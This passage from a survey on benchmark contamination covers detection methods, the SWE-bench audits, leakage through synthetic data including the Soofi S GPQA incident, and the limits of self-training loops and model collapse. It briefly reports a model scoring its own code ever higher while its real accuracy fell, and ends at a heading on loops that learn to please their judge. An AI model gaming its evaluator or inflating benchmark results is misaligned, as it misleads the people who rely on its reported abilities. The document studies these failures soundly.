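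Their own method, Self-Critique, looks for a different trace. Reinforcement learning tends to narrow a model to one way of solving the problems it was rewarded for. The narrowing shows in the entropy at each token,

*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*)

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens *v*. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and high when many are plausible. Low entropy alone proves little, because reinforcement learning also lowers it on problems outside the training data. Self-Critique therefore checks whether the model can change course:

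1. The model solves the problem, always choosing the most likely token, and the auditor records the sequence of entropies *E*₁.
2. The auditor shows the model its own solution, asks for a different one, and records *E*₂.
3. The auditor compares the two sequences, after filling up the shorter one with zeros:

score = cos(*E*₁, *E*₂) × (shorter length / longer length)

A high score means that the second attempt followed much the same path as the first, which suggests that the problem was in the reinforcement learning data. The method's average AUC was 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.64 for DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, compared with 0.59 and 0.54 for the best existing method.

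These figures are modest, and some rest on very few problems. Each AIME test compared 15 planted problems with 15 clean ones, so an AUC of 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.09. The advantage held up when Tao and colleagues trained a smaller model with three different reinforcement learning algorithms (0.60 to 0.61). But a detector with an AUC of 0.70 ranks a clean problem above a leaked one in three pairs out of ten, so it can't reliably show whether a single question leaked. The detector also needs some token probabilities, though those of the three most likely tokens at each step are nearly enough.

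Reinforcement learning can also hide an earlier leak. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes models whose scores were inflated because they had learned test questions during supervised fine-tuning. When the researchers then trained these models with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the AUC of every detector fell on every benchmark. More training reduced it further, although the models did not forget the leaked material. Many self-improvement loops use this kind of reinforcement learning, so an audit of the final model may miss a leak that an audit of the starting model would have found.

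### Asking the model to recite

Auditors of a closed model can test only its output. One method is to give the model the first part of a test question and check whether it continues with the original wording. These tests have cast doubt on reinforcement learning gains reported for Qwen2.5 models. They have no guaranteed false positive rate, as Oren and colleagues point out, and they detect only memorization strong enough to show up in the output.

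OpenAI used a more elaborate version in its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, in which GPT-5 probed another model over 15 turns. For each task, GPT-5 received the identifier, the description, the reference fix and the tests. It could vary its instructions to the model being tested and supply the first words of a reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new task-specific information had appeared. Because GPT-5 could leak the answers, a second judge checked the strongest cases for hints. OpenAI's researchers then read the examples they published.

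As described earlier, Gemini reproduced details of a fix when given only the task's identifier, while the published prompts for GPT-5.2 and Claude revealed more of the task. OpenAI did not report how many tasks produced strong evidence of contamination. It also did not report a control, such as the same probe on tasks created after the models were trained, which would show how often a capable model can guess such details.

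A separate review looked for faulty tests with the opposite effect, which reject correct solutions and so lower an honest score. OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description left open. One test imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix under any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that was not in the description. For example, one task describes a single bug, but its tests cover three.

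The 59.4% amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, and there may be more among the tasks OpenAI did not review. The percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark because OpenAI chose the tasks it reviewed for their difficulty.

The faulty tests also helped reveal leakage. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A model can solve such a task by guessing the unstated requirement or by remembering the project's code. If memory explains all 31, it added 6.2 points to the model's benchmark score. But GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the easier requirements, and OpenAI published its reasoning for only one of these tasks. Memory may also have helped on ordinary tasks, which this count leaves out.

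### What happened to the replacement

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro partly because no model had reproduced a complete reference fix for any task when OpenAI probed for contamination. One day later, the post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 random tasks, done with Claude's help. Many tests barely checked the required behaviour. One wrongly required an operator meaning "is not one of" to return false for a value that was not in the list.

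*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a note in OpenAI's April 2026 launch of GPT-5.5 that "labs have noted evidence of memorization" on SWE-bench Pro. Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.7 had a similar footnote. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark because some models had copied fixes from the projects' commit histories.

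OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%).

Some of the faults raise scores because the tests are too weak to catch incomplete fixes. The agents' review found that this was the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers put the figure at 9.4%. Subtracting these leaves 23% to 25% of tasks whose tests were too strict or whose descriptions were vague or misleading. A solver that failed all of those could score at most about 77%, but the best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some of them. It may have guessed or remembered the hidden requirements, or the reviewers may have judged the tasks too harshly. The labels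 for individual tasks would help settle this, but Ganhotra notes that OpenAI has not published them.

### Planting questions to measure the inflation

Developers can go beyond detection and estimate how many points a leak added. Wei and colleagues propose spiking the training data, which means deliberately planting some test questions in it, each a known number of times, and keeping others out. After training, the developer computes a detector score *s*, such as Min-K%++, for both groups and fits a curve that turns the score into a probability of contamination:

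*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a*·*s* + *b*)))

The curve has only two unknowns, *a* and *b*, and about ten planted questions are enough to fit it. Wei and colleagues' correction formula, given earlier, also requires *q*, the chance of a correct answer without the leak. They estimate *q* from another model's confidence in the correct answer, adjusted on questions known to be clean. This takes several hundred questions.

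The correction was tested on pairs of models with 8 billion weights. Both models in a pair trained on the same 500 billion tokens, but one model's training data also included planted test questions, so the other model's score showed what the clean score should be. Each simulated test had 500 questions, 30% of them contaminated. The table gives the typical error on MMLU, in percentage points, without correction and with the combined estimate that uses both *p* and *q*.

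| Contaminated questions | Copies | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 1 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| random | 16 | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| random | 64 or 256 | 13.1 | 1.8 |
| easy ones | 64 or 256 | 0.5 | 11.2 |
| medium ones | 64 or 256 | 10.3 | 2.0 |
| hard ones | 64 or 256 | 29.2 | 15.4 |

The correction works very well when leaks are heavy and random. When the leaked questions were easy, it added far more error than it removed, because the model would have answered most of them correctly anyway and there was almost nothing to subtract. It removed only about half of the error when the leaked questions were hard.

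Developers can do this without using up test questions. A simpler correction that uses only *p* worked almost as well on MMLU when the planted texts were Wikipedia passages (an error of 5.5 points, against 4.7 with MMLU questions).

Wei and colleagues studied only exact copies, so nobody yet knows how well the correction handles paraphrases. They also count any improvement on questions outside the leak as real generalisation, an assumption the MuSR experiment gives reason to doubt. Outsiders can't use the method without the developer's cooperation.

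### What a positive and a negative result show

A positive result is evidence that the model was trained on the test or something close to it. A tiny *p* from the exchangeability test points to the benchmark file itself, while a high CoDeC score may reflect any data of the same kind. Neither result shows how many points the leak added, and a leak does not necessarily explain a rise in the score. If the starting model had already memorised the same questions equally well, the leak inflated both scores and the difference between them may be real. An auditor of a self-improvement claim therefore needs to test for contamination in the models from both before and after the loop.

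A negative result has two possible explanations: the model is clean, or the audit was too weak to find the leak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, show how to tell in advance what an audit could find. Let *e* be the difference between a detector's average score on seen and on clean questions, divided by the standard deviation of its scores on clean ones. If the auditor accepts a 5% rate of false alarms, the smallest leaked share that an audit of *m* questions will detect four times out of five is roughly

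2.486 / (*e* · √*m*)

The AUCs that Wei and colleagues measured for Min-K% on MMLU can be put into this formula. If the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.55 corresponds to an *e* of about 0.17 and an AUC of 0.77 to about 1.04. The smallest detectable leaks are then:

| Questions in the test | Each leaked once | Each leaked 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | none detectable | 44% of the test |
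| 500 | 64% | 11% |
| 5,000 | 20% | 3% |

A negative result from this detector would provide no evidence about whether a model had trained on a single copy of a test the size of AIME, even if that copy included every question.

The real limits are probably worse, because the formula assumes that the auditor knows exactly how the detector scores clean questions of the same kind. In six of the settings that Shihab and colleagues examined, the seen and clean texts came from different sources, and a classifier given only the texts could tell them apart. In nine others, where the texts matched, the sample sizes from the formula were unreliable. Shihab and colleagues now recommend simulating the whole audit beforehand.

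They also planted four copies of each of 200 questions in the training data of a small model. Exact copies left the strongest trace, followed by paraphrases and then questions with scrambled words. The apparent trace from planting only the answers was drift that also occurred in models given the same training without the planted material.

*EvalSafetyGap* points out that even a powerful audit covers only models that have already been trained, because the next model may train on a benchmark that the last one did not. Newly written questions avoid this problem until they leak into training data.

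## Synthetic data that carries the test with it

Language models now write a lot of the text that other models train on. In a self-improvement loop, a model may also write its own exercises, which the survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* describes as "entirely new experience". The model learned to write exercises from its own training data, so if those data included a benchmark, parts of it can turn up in the exercises, even if the wording is new.

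### From the test to the student

Some models have memorized benchmarks in great detail. In the continuation test from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, along with the reference solutions. It reproduced the misspelling "examble" from one problem, and also wrote out 80.1% of GSM8K.

A developer would probably notice word-for-word copies in a new training set. Leakage is harder to spot when a developer asks such a model for practice problems:

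1. A model, the generator, trains on text that contains a test item.
2. Asked for practice problems, it writes one that is close to the remembered item but has new names, numbers or wording.
3. A filter compares the problem with the test, finds no long run of shared words and lets it through.
4. Another model, the student, trains on the problem. In a self-improvement loop, the generator and the student are the same model.

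One HumanEval problem, `sum_to_n`, is to write a function that "sums numbers from 1 to n". *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports a close match in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 instructions and answers generated by OpenAI's model Davinci-003. The CodeAlpaca task is to write a "summation of all numbers between 1 to n", and its solution, `sum_all_nums`, adds the numbers in a loop, while HumanEval's uses a single line. The longest run of words the two descriptions share is "1 to n", so a filter that checks for 10 or 13 shared words in a row would miss the match. Developers later trained several well-known models on CodeAlpaca, including Tulu.

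Researchers used GPT-4 to compare each HumanEval problem with the closest text in CodeAlpaca, and it flagged 21 of the 164 problems (12.8%) as having a reworded version there. This does not prove that Davinci-003 had memorised HumanEval, because a model that had never seen the benchmark could easily have written a standard beginner's exercise such as adding up the numbers to *n*. The same method found reworded versions of 18.9% of HumanEval in a sample of The Stack, a collection of public source code, although that sample was 25 times as large. The student model gets the same practice whatever the origin of the exercises, just as it does from the semantic duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found in ordinary training text. To show that a generator had passed on problems from a test, researchers would have to compare its exercises with those of a similar generator that had never trained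 on the test.

Contamination also gets harder to trace as models train on each other's outputs. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that after repeated crawling, distillation and synthesis, it is hard to guarantee that no close variant of a test question has entered the training data.

### What reworded questions do to a score

Yang and colleagues also measured how much training on reworded test questions can raise a score. They had a strong model such as GPT-4 rewrite each question until a contamination detector no longer flagged it. They then fine-tuned small open models on these rephrased samples and tested them on the original questions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

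| Benchmark | Model | Before | After training on the reworded test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 7B | 45.3 | 88.5 |
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8 | 89.9 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 7B | 14.6 | 86.7 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 7B | 32.9 | 67.7 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0 | 81.1 |

GPT-4 scored 67.0% on HumanEval at the time. For the MMLU rows, the rewriting left the answer options unchanged. When it changed the options too, the two models reached 82.0% and 85.9%. Translation also preserved much of the benefit. CodeLlama 13B scored 67.1% on the Python problems after training on versions in five other programming languages.

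To test the detectors, Yang and colleagues mixed 100 pairs of original and reworded questions with 100 random pairs. A filter for ten shared words caught none of the reworded pairs. Embedding search did well on many English rewordings, but with an English-language embedding model it missed nearly all the Chinese translations. Their own tool, the LLM decontaminator, combines embedding search with GPT-4 as a judge, much like the search for duplicates in Olmo 3's data. Its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, was at least 0.94 on every kind of rewording they tried.

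The gains in the table are an upper range, because the models trained only on the reworded questions, with 16 passes over them for MMLU. The experiment also had no comparison group that trained on different questions of the same kind. Llama 2 was so weak at arithmetic that training on any word problems might have helped it. The later MuSR experiments filled this gap, and their gains on unseen mysteries suggest that some of the benefit of training on reworded questions comes from practice with the type of question.

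*CleanScore* (2026) reports the reverse experiment. Four models, each from a different family, trained on the original wording of a hundred test items and then answered both the originals and paraphrases. Much of the gain carried over to the paraphrases. An audit that compares scores on original and reworded questions measures only the difference between them, which was about 6 points here. A model that does equally well on both may therefore still have gained part of its score from the leak.

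### How GPQA got into Soofi S

In 2026, reworded test questions accidentally reached Soofi S, a large open German-English base model. A publicly funded German consortium built the model, which has about 32 billion weights. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) disclose the incident in a revised version of their technical report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*.

For the later part of pretraining, the team prepared a dataset called QA-base, which was meant to contain paraphrased questions from the official training sets of 25 benchmarks, in English and German. Shortly after the release, outside users noticed that it also contained paraphrased questions from GPQA, including GPQA Diamond, in both languages. The team checked its pipeline and confirmed this.

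The team's software brought in GPQA's test questions because it selected questions labeled "train." GPQA has no training set, but Hugging Face, the site that hosts it, applies that label by default to the single file group containing the test questions. The same mistake brought in questions from TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks, three benchmarks for which the team had reported no scores.

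QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data prepared for that stage of training, and the GPQA questions were only part of QA-base. During the stage, the model's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4%. The rise was gradual and did not stand out, since the model's score also rose by 18.3 points on HumanEval and by 9.0 points on the science and mathematics part of MMLU. Droste and colleagues describe such inflation as "indistinguishable, at the trajectory level, from genuine capability gains".

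Some of the 11.1 points may well be genuine, because the stage also included a lot of new material on science and reasoning. Droste and colleagues do not estimate how much the leak added. Measuring that would take a second training run without the GPQA questions.

The leak came to light because the team had published its data. The revised report leaves out the GPQA results and recalculates every model's averages without them, and the team has released a cleaned dataset. The team now checks each source against a list of genuine training sets, which deals with the cause of the leak. It also searches for n-gram overlap between the final training data and its benchmarks, but that search would probably have missed the leaked questions because they were paraphrases.

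GPQA Diamond no longer separates the strongest models. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists a top score of 95.45%, and the company has stopped running the test on new releases. But a few leaked questions can still change the rank of a base model that scores around 40%.

Some developers avoid the problem by leaving synthetic data out. Microsoft AI (2026) used no text generated by language models to pretrain MAI-Thinking-1, and tried to remove AI-written pages from the material it collected. To the extent that the filtering works, this keeps test questions from entering the training data through model-generated text, but they can still enter through web pages where people have copied them.

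### Data that only resembles the benchmark

Even the corrected QA-base consists of questions modelled on benchmarks. Droste and colleagues compare it to data that went into Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, so the practice is not unusual. Such benchmark-adjacent data resemble a test without containing its questions, so even a perfect search for leaked or reworded questions would not flag them. Optimising a model for a benchmark in this way is called benchmaxxing.

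In *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues compared training on benchmark-adjacent data with training on the test set itself. They ran controlled experiments on models of different sizes, using models trained without the additional data as a baseline. They found that benchmark-adjacent data could inflate scores as much as the test set did.

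Their measure, the Inflation Score, compares the benchmark with a held-out set that calls for the same capability. It is the amount by which the additional data widen the gap between the two:

Inflation Score = (*B*₁ − *H*₁) − (*B*₀ − *H*₀)

Here *B* is accuracy on the benchmark, *H* is accuracy on the held-out set, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the baseline model and the model trained with the additional data. Suppose the baseline scores 40% on the benchmark and 38% on the held-out set, and the second model scores 62% and 45%. The Inflation Score is (62 − 45) − (40 − 38) = 15 points, because the benchmark score rose by 22 points and the held-out score rose by 7. If the held-out score had risen to 60%, the Inflation Score would be zero and the whole gain would look like a real improvement in the skill.

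The result depends heavily on the choice of held-out set, as the MuSR experiment described earlier shows. Olmo 3's gain from reworded mysteries has an Inflation Score of about zero when the held-out set is the half of the benchmark it had not seen, but (87.5 − 29.8) − (66.0 − 28.3) = 20 points when the held-out set is the separate benchmark TrueDetective. Neither choice is good, because the unseen half shares the benchmark's quirks and Olmo 3 scored near chance on TrueDetective. Thankaraj and colleagues therefore match the held-out set to the benchmark by capability.

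Factory-GSM is a rewritten version of GSM8K that keeps the structure of each solution but changes the setting of the problem. A model that has learned the arithmetic should be able to apply it in a new setting. The models trained on benchmark-adjacent data did substantially worse on Factory-GSM, which suggests they had learned shortcuts tied to the original benchmark.

Thankaraj and colleagues compared gradients to detect such data. A training example's gradient is the direction in which it would push the model's weights. Two problems can differ in wording and topic and still push the weights in nearly the same direction. Gradient similarity picked out benchmark-specific training better than embedding similarity did, though not perfectly. An audit of 46 publicly available models showed patterns similar to those in the controlled experiments.

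Recent coding agents show the same kind of drop in their scores. MaxxBench changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a programming benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* ran both versions and found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. But the changed tasks may be harder. Ruling that out would require a model known to have had no practice for the original tasks, which is the role of the baseline in the Inflation Score.

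### When practice is fair

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use the term "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about a test during training. The term covers both training on practice questions in the test's format and choosing the mix of pretraining data by its effect on benchmark scores. They regard this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but object to comparing models that have had different amounts of it.

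They tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion weights, and fitted this formula to the scores:

*A* = *α* · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θ* · *N* + *r*

*A* is accuracy, *C* is the computation used for pretraining, and *r* is the accuracy of random guessing. Models score at chance until log *C* reaches the threshold *c*, and *α* sets how fast they improve after that. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023, by which time developers had begun to describe such practices in their reports, and 0 for older models. *θ* is therefore the advantage of newer models at equal computation, which was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

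Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model on the same practice questions. For MMLU, these were about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. Afterwards *θ*, the newer models' advantage over the older ones, was 0.5 points on both tests and no longer statistically significant.

They also ran a check using only older models, giving practice to one copy of each. The practised copies outscored the unpractised ones by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, leads similar to those the newer models had shown earlier. After they gave the other copies practice too, the lead fell to 0.6 points on both benchmarks.

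Memorised questions probably don't explain the newer models' lead on MMLU. On two other benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, the newer models had no advantage when each answer was scored by the probability the model assigned to its text. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions as multiple choice, with all the options listed, the newer models led by roughly as much as on MMLU, because they had become better at answering multiple-choice questions.

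Skill at multiple choice is of little use outside tests, but solving word problems is a real skill that is normally learned through practice. *FLAMES*, by Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues, compared ten ways of generating mathematics problems and found that practice data built from GSM8K and MATH also improved results on harder, competition-level benchmarks. We would expect this if models learned mathematics from the practice and not just the quirks of the two tests.

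*Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) adds evidence from a model trained on its own writing. The researchers split these texts by embedding similarity to GSM8K questions and trained separate models on the more similar and less similar texts. GSM8K scores improved by almost the same amount with both sets, so similarity to the test did not explain the gain. But the study measured similarity with embeddings, which Thankaraj and colleagues found to be the weaker way to detect benchmark-specific training.

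The line between practice and leakage is blurred even in official training sets. In one GSM8K test question, Emil is 19, and when he turns 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. In a GSM8K training question, Diane is 16, and when she turns 30 she will be half Alex's age and twice Allison's. Both questions ask for the sum of the other two people's present ages. The answers are 50 and 47, but the method is identical. For a student, working through Diane's problem would be legitimate preparation for Emil's. Yang and colleagues worry that models trained on such pairs mostly memorise the solution pattern, and they leave open whether this counts as contamination.

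In plainer cases of overlap, a training problem is a reworded test problem. One problem in the MATH test set is to count the three-digit positive integers that are multiples of 11, and one in the training set is to count the positive three-digit numbers divisible by 11. Yang and colleagues found that MATH's training set contains rewordings of 79 of the 5,000 test problems, and that MathInstruct, a larger collection that draws on it, contains rewordings of 769.

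Much of the disagreement is about what the score is supposed to represent. If a company wants a model to fix bugs in one programming language, it can train the model on such bugs, and a test made up of similar bugs will measure the result fairly. GSM8K, by contrast, is usually treated as a sample of mathematical reasoning in general. If a developer trains a model on problems written to resemble GSM8K's, the score can rise much more than the model's general reasoning improves, and the benchmark stops being representative even though the model has never seen its questions.

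An auditor could apply the adjustment of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues to a self-improvement claim by fine-tuning the models from before and after the loop on the same practice data. If that closes the gap between their benchmark scores, ordinary practice data could have produced the same measured gain, though the loop may still have produced a more useful model.

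## Training on a model's own outputs

A model trained on a random sample of its own outputs would mostly learn to do what it already does. Self-training loops therefore filter the outputs before training on them. The filter has to supply information that the outputs lack, and the main loops differ in where that information comes from.

### Keeping reasoning that reaches the known answer

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, described an early loop of this kind. It needs questions with known answers and about ten examples of written-out reasoning:

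1. The model reads the examples, then writes its reasoning and an answer for each question.
2. The loop keeps the reasoning that led to a correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the loop reveals the correct answer and asks for reasoning that leads to it. If the model gets there, the loop keeps the reasoning and deletes the hint.
4. The original model trains on everything the loop kept, and the resulting model starts the next round.

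Without the third step, the loop stalls once the model stops solving new questions.

The outside information is the answer key. Using the key in the loop raised the score of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, from 36.6% to 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a five-option test of everyday knowledge. The key also helps without the loop. When Zelikman and colleagues trained GPT-J to give the correct answers with no reasoning, it reached 60.0%, so learning from its own reasoning added about 12.5 points. On GSM8K, GPT-J started at 3.1% and reached 5.8% with training on answers alone and 10.7% with the loop.

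They ran the loop until accuracy levelled off and reported the best result. Chance variation on the 1,221 CommonsenseQA questions is about 1.3 points, so picking the best result could have added a point or two, but not twelve.

The filter checks only the final answer, so it also keeps bad reasoning that happens to reach the right one. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 30% of five-option questions and guesses on the other 70%. It gets 30% + 14% = 44% right, and about a third of the reasoning the filter keeps is unsound. With two options, the share rises to more than half. Zelikman and colleagues name two-option questions as a limitation of the method. They also found that sampling at a higher temperature produced more correct answers with faulty reasoning, and that models trained on these did worse.

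### Loops without an answer key

*Absolute Zero* (2025) uses no question set. A pretrained model proposes short programs and inputs for them, and a computer runs each program to get the correct output. This yields three kinds of task: predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from examples and a description. When the model proposes a program with an input, its prompt includes earlier tasks for reference. The training loop accepts the new task only if the program runs, passes a safety check and gives the same output every time. The same model then learns to solve the tasks.

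The outside information here comes from running the code, as in the bug-fixing loop described earlier. In R-Zero, the model also sets its own tasks, but the filter accepts the answer that most of the model's samples agree on, so the filter adds no outside information.

The "zero data" in the full title of *Absolute Zero* refers only to the self-play stage of training, which starts from a model pretrained on ordinary text that may have included benchmarks. Running a program to confirm the answer to a task doesn't show whether the task is new.

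In a self-judging loop, the model marks its own answers. In the version Zhou studied, the model writes four answers to each of 128 questions per round and judges each one. It then trains to prefer an answer it accepted over one it rejected for the same question. The loop receives no outside information about correctness, so it can help only if the model recognises correct answers better than it produces them.

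### How much a filter can add

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn this condition into a measurable quantity, the generation-verification gap:

gap = accuracy of the answers the filter keeps − accuracy of all the model's answers

Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and is right 40 times. The table shows what three different judges would add.

| The judge accepts | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Accuracy of kept answers | Gap |
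|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of right, 40% of wrong | 32 | 24 | 57% | +17 points |
| 60% of right, 60% of wrong | 24 | 36 | 40% | 0 |
| 50% of right, 70% of wrong | 20 | 42 | 32% | −8 points |

If the model learns to imitate the kept answers perfectly, its new accuracy will equal theirs. One round of training therefore raises accuracy by the difference between the kept answers' accuracy and the model's previous accuracy, give or take the error in imitation. The second judge rejects 40% of the answers, but training on the ones it keeps produces no gain.

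Song and colleagues measured the gap by sampling 128 answers per question. On GSM8K and MATH, almost no method of judging answers gave small models such as Qwen-2 0.5B a positive gap. On trivia questions, even the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, which answered 41% correctly, had a gap of less than one point, because a model that does not know a fact usually can't recognise it either. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking is much easier than solving, the same model solved 8.8% but had a gap of 17 points. The three smaller Qwen-2 models had almost no gap on these puzzles, apparently because they could not check a grid reliably.

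The gap also shrinks as the loop repeats. When Song and colleagues tested four Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all model sizes. The models' answers also became less varied, which is relevant to whether self-training adds ability.

In the first round, two of the models gained more accuracy than the gap allowed. Fine-tuning had taught them to put answers in the format the benchmark required, so the scoring program recognised correct answers it had previously missed. Comparing scores before and after training would have made this look like progress in mathematics.

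### Model collapse

Training on unfiltered outputs can make a model worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse. Each generation of models learns from the previous generation's outputs and drifts away from the original data.

When models are trained on the outputs of earlier models, rare content disappears first. Suppose a phrase turns up once in a thousand texts. A sample of 1,000 texts will miss it 37% of the time, and a model that copies the frequencies in that sample will never write it. Later, the outputs narrow until they hardly resemble the original data. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance eventually shrinks to zero when each model fits a normal distribution to a fixed number of samples from the previous one.

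They also fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text and trained each later generation on text written by the one before. The models got worse at predicting real text. Given a passage about medieval church building, the fifth generation wrote about something that "had been translated into more than 100" languages. The decline was smaller when each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original data. But those models also made ten passes through their data instead of five, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the original data.

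In the harsher version of this experiment, each generation's data replaced the previous generation's. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, point out that data on the web accumulate instead, and compare the two cases in linear regression. They fit the first model to *T* real data points with *d* input variables and noise of variance *σ*². Each model then generates new outputs for the same inputs, with fresh noise, and they fit the next model to those outputs.

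Let *w*ₙ be the weights of the *n*th model, and *e*ₙ the error that the noise in round *n* would cause on its own. Under replacement, the new model inherits the old one's weights plus a new error:

*w*ₙ = *w*ₙ₋₁ + *e*ₙ

The errors are independent, so their expected squares add up, and the test error grows in proportion to the number of rounds:

error = *n* · *σ*²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1)

Under accumulation, the *n*th model is fitted to *n* batches of equal size, which amounts to averaging the fits to each batch. The first *n* − 1 batches together give *w*ₙ₋₁, and the new batch alone gives *w*ₙ₋₁ + *e*ₙ. The average is

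*w*ₙ = *w*ₙ₋₁ + *e*ₙ/*n*

Squaring turns the factor 1/*n* into 1/*n*², so the test error becomes

error = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) · *σ*²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times the first model's under replacement but only 1.63 times under accumulation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider discarding the old data but generating a synthetic set each round as large as the accumulated one. The error then grows with the logarithm of *n*, to about 5.2 times the first model's after 100 rounds, so keeping the old data limits the error more than generating the same amount of new data does.

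In their experiments with language models of 9 to 125 million weights, test loss rose in every configuration when synthetic stories replaced the previous data, and stayed level or fell when they were added to it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the original data need not be human-written for accumulation to prevent the rise. An image model's error still rose when data accumulated, but much more slowly than when it was replaced.

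A bounded error is not enough to support a claim of self-improvement. In the regression result, every later model is worse than the first, even under accumulation. Such a loop needs information from outside to improve on its starting point.

### Filtered data over many rounds

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a filter to the regression setting. A verifier accepts a synthetic data point if it is close enough to the prediction from the verifier's own estimate of the weights. Filtering reduces noise, so the first rounds can improve the model. But each round also pulls the model towards the verifier's estimate, and with ever more samples the model converges to that estimate, faster if the verifier is stricter.

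A simple case shows how early gains can reverse. Let the true value be 0, the model's starting value 1.0 and the verifier's estimate −0.5, and suppose each round halves the distance between the model and the verifier. The model's value moves to 0.25, then −0.125, then −0.31. Its error falls from 1.0 to 0.125 in two rounds and then rises towards 0.5. A developer who stopped after two rounds would report a large, real gain, but would be wrong to expect further rounds to add to it.

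Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it 40 times on the best tenth of its own images, as judged by a verifier. On a measure of image quality where lower is better, it reached 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. But the strongest verifier had been trained on those same 60,000 images, so the retraining passed information from them to the generator. Verifiers trained on fewer images produced smaller gains or made the generator worse.

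*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) reports much worse results for four programming models. In each of five rounds, a model trained on 5,000 programs it had written. Some runs used fixed filters, which checked that a program compiled or that it was long enough and not too repetitive. Others picked the quarter of programs that the model itself scored highest. The table gives accuracy in percent on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with stricter tests, for the best filter of each type.

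| Model | Start | No filter | Fixed filter | Model's own scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1B) | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

Every run ended well below its starting score. Song, Cai and Zhao conclude that stable training needs external checks, but their results only partly support this, because the models' own scores did better than the fixed filters in three of the four rows. The fixed filters were external to the models but carried little information about correctness. In the last round for Qwen2.5-Coder, the share of kept programs that ran rose from 33% to 90% with the compile check, but a program can run and still give the wrong answer. None of the filters tested whether a program solved its task, so the experiment does not contradict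 the gains from *STaR*, where the filter used known answers.

In the clearest failure, a model gave its own programs increasingly high scores while its benchmark accuracy fell. If a judge gives everything the model writes the same high score, filtering has no effect and the generation-verification gap is zero.

### How a loop learns to please its judge

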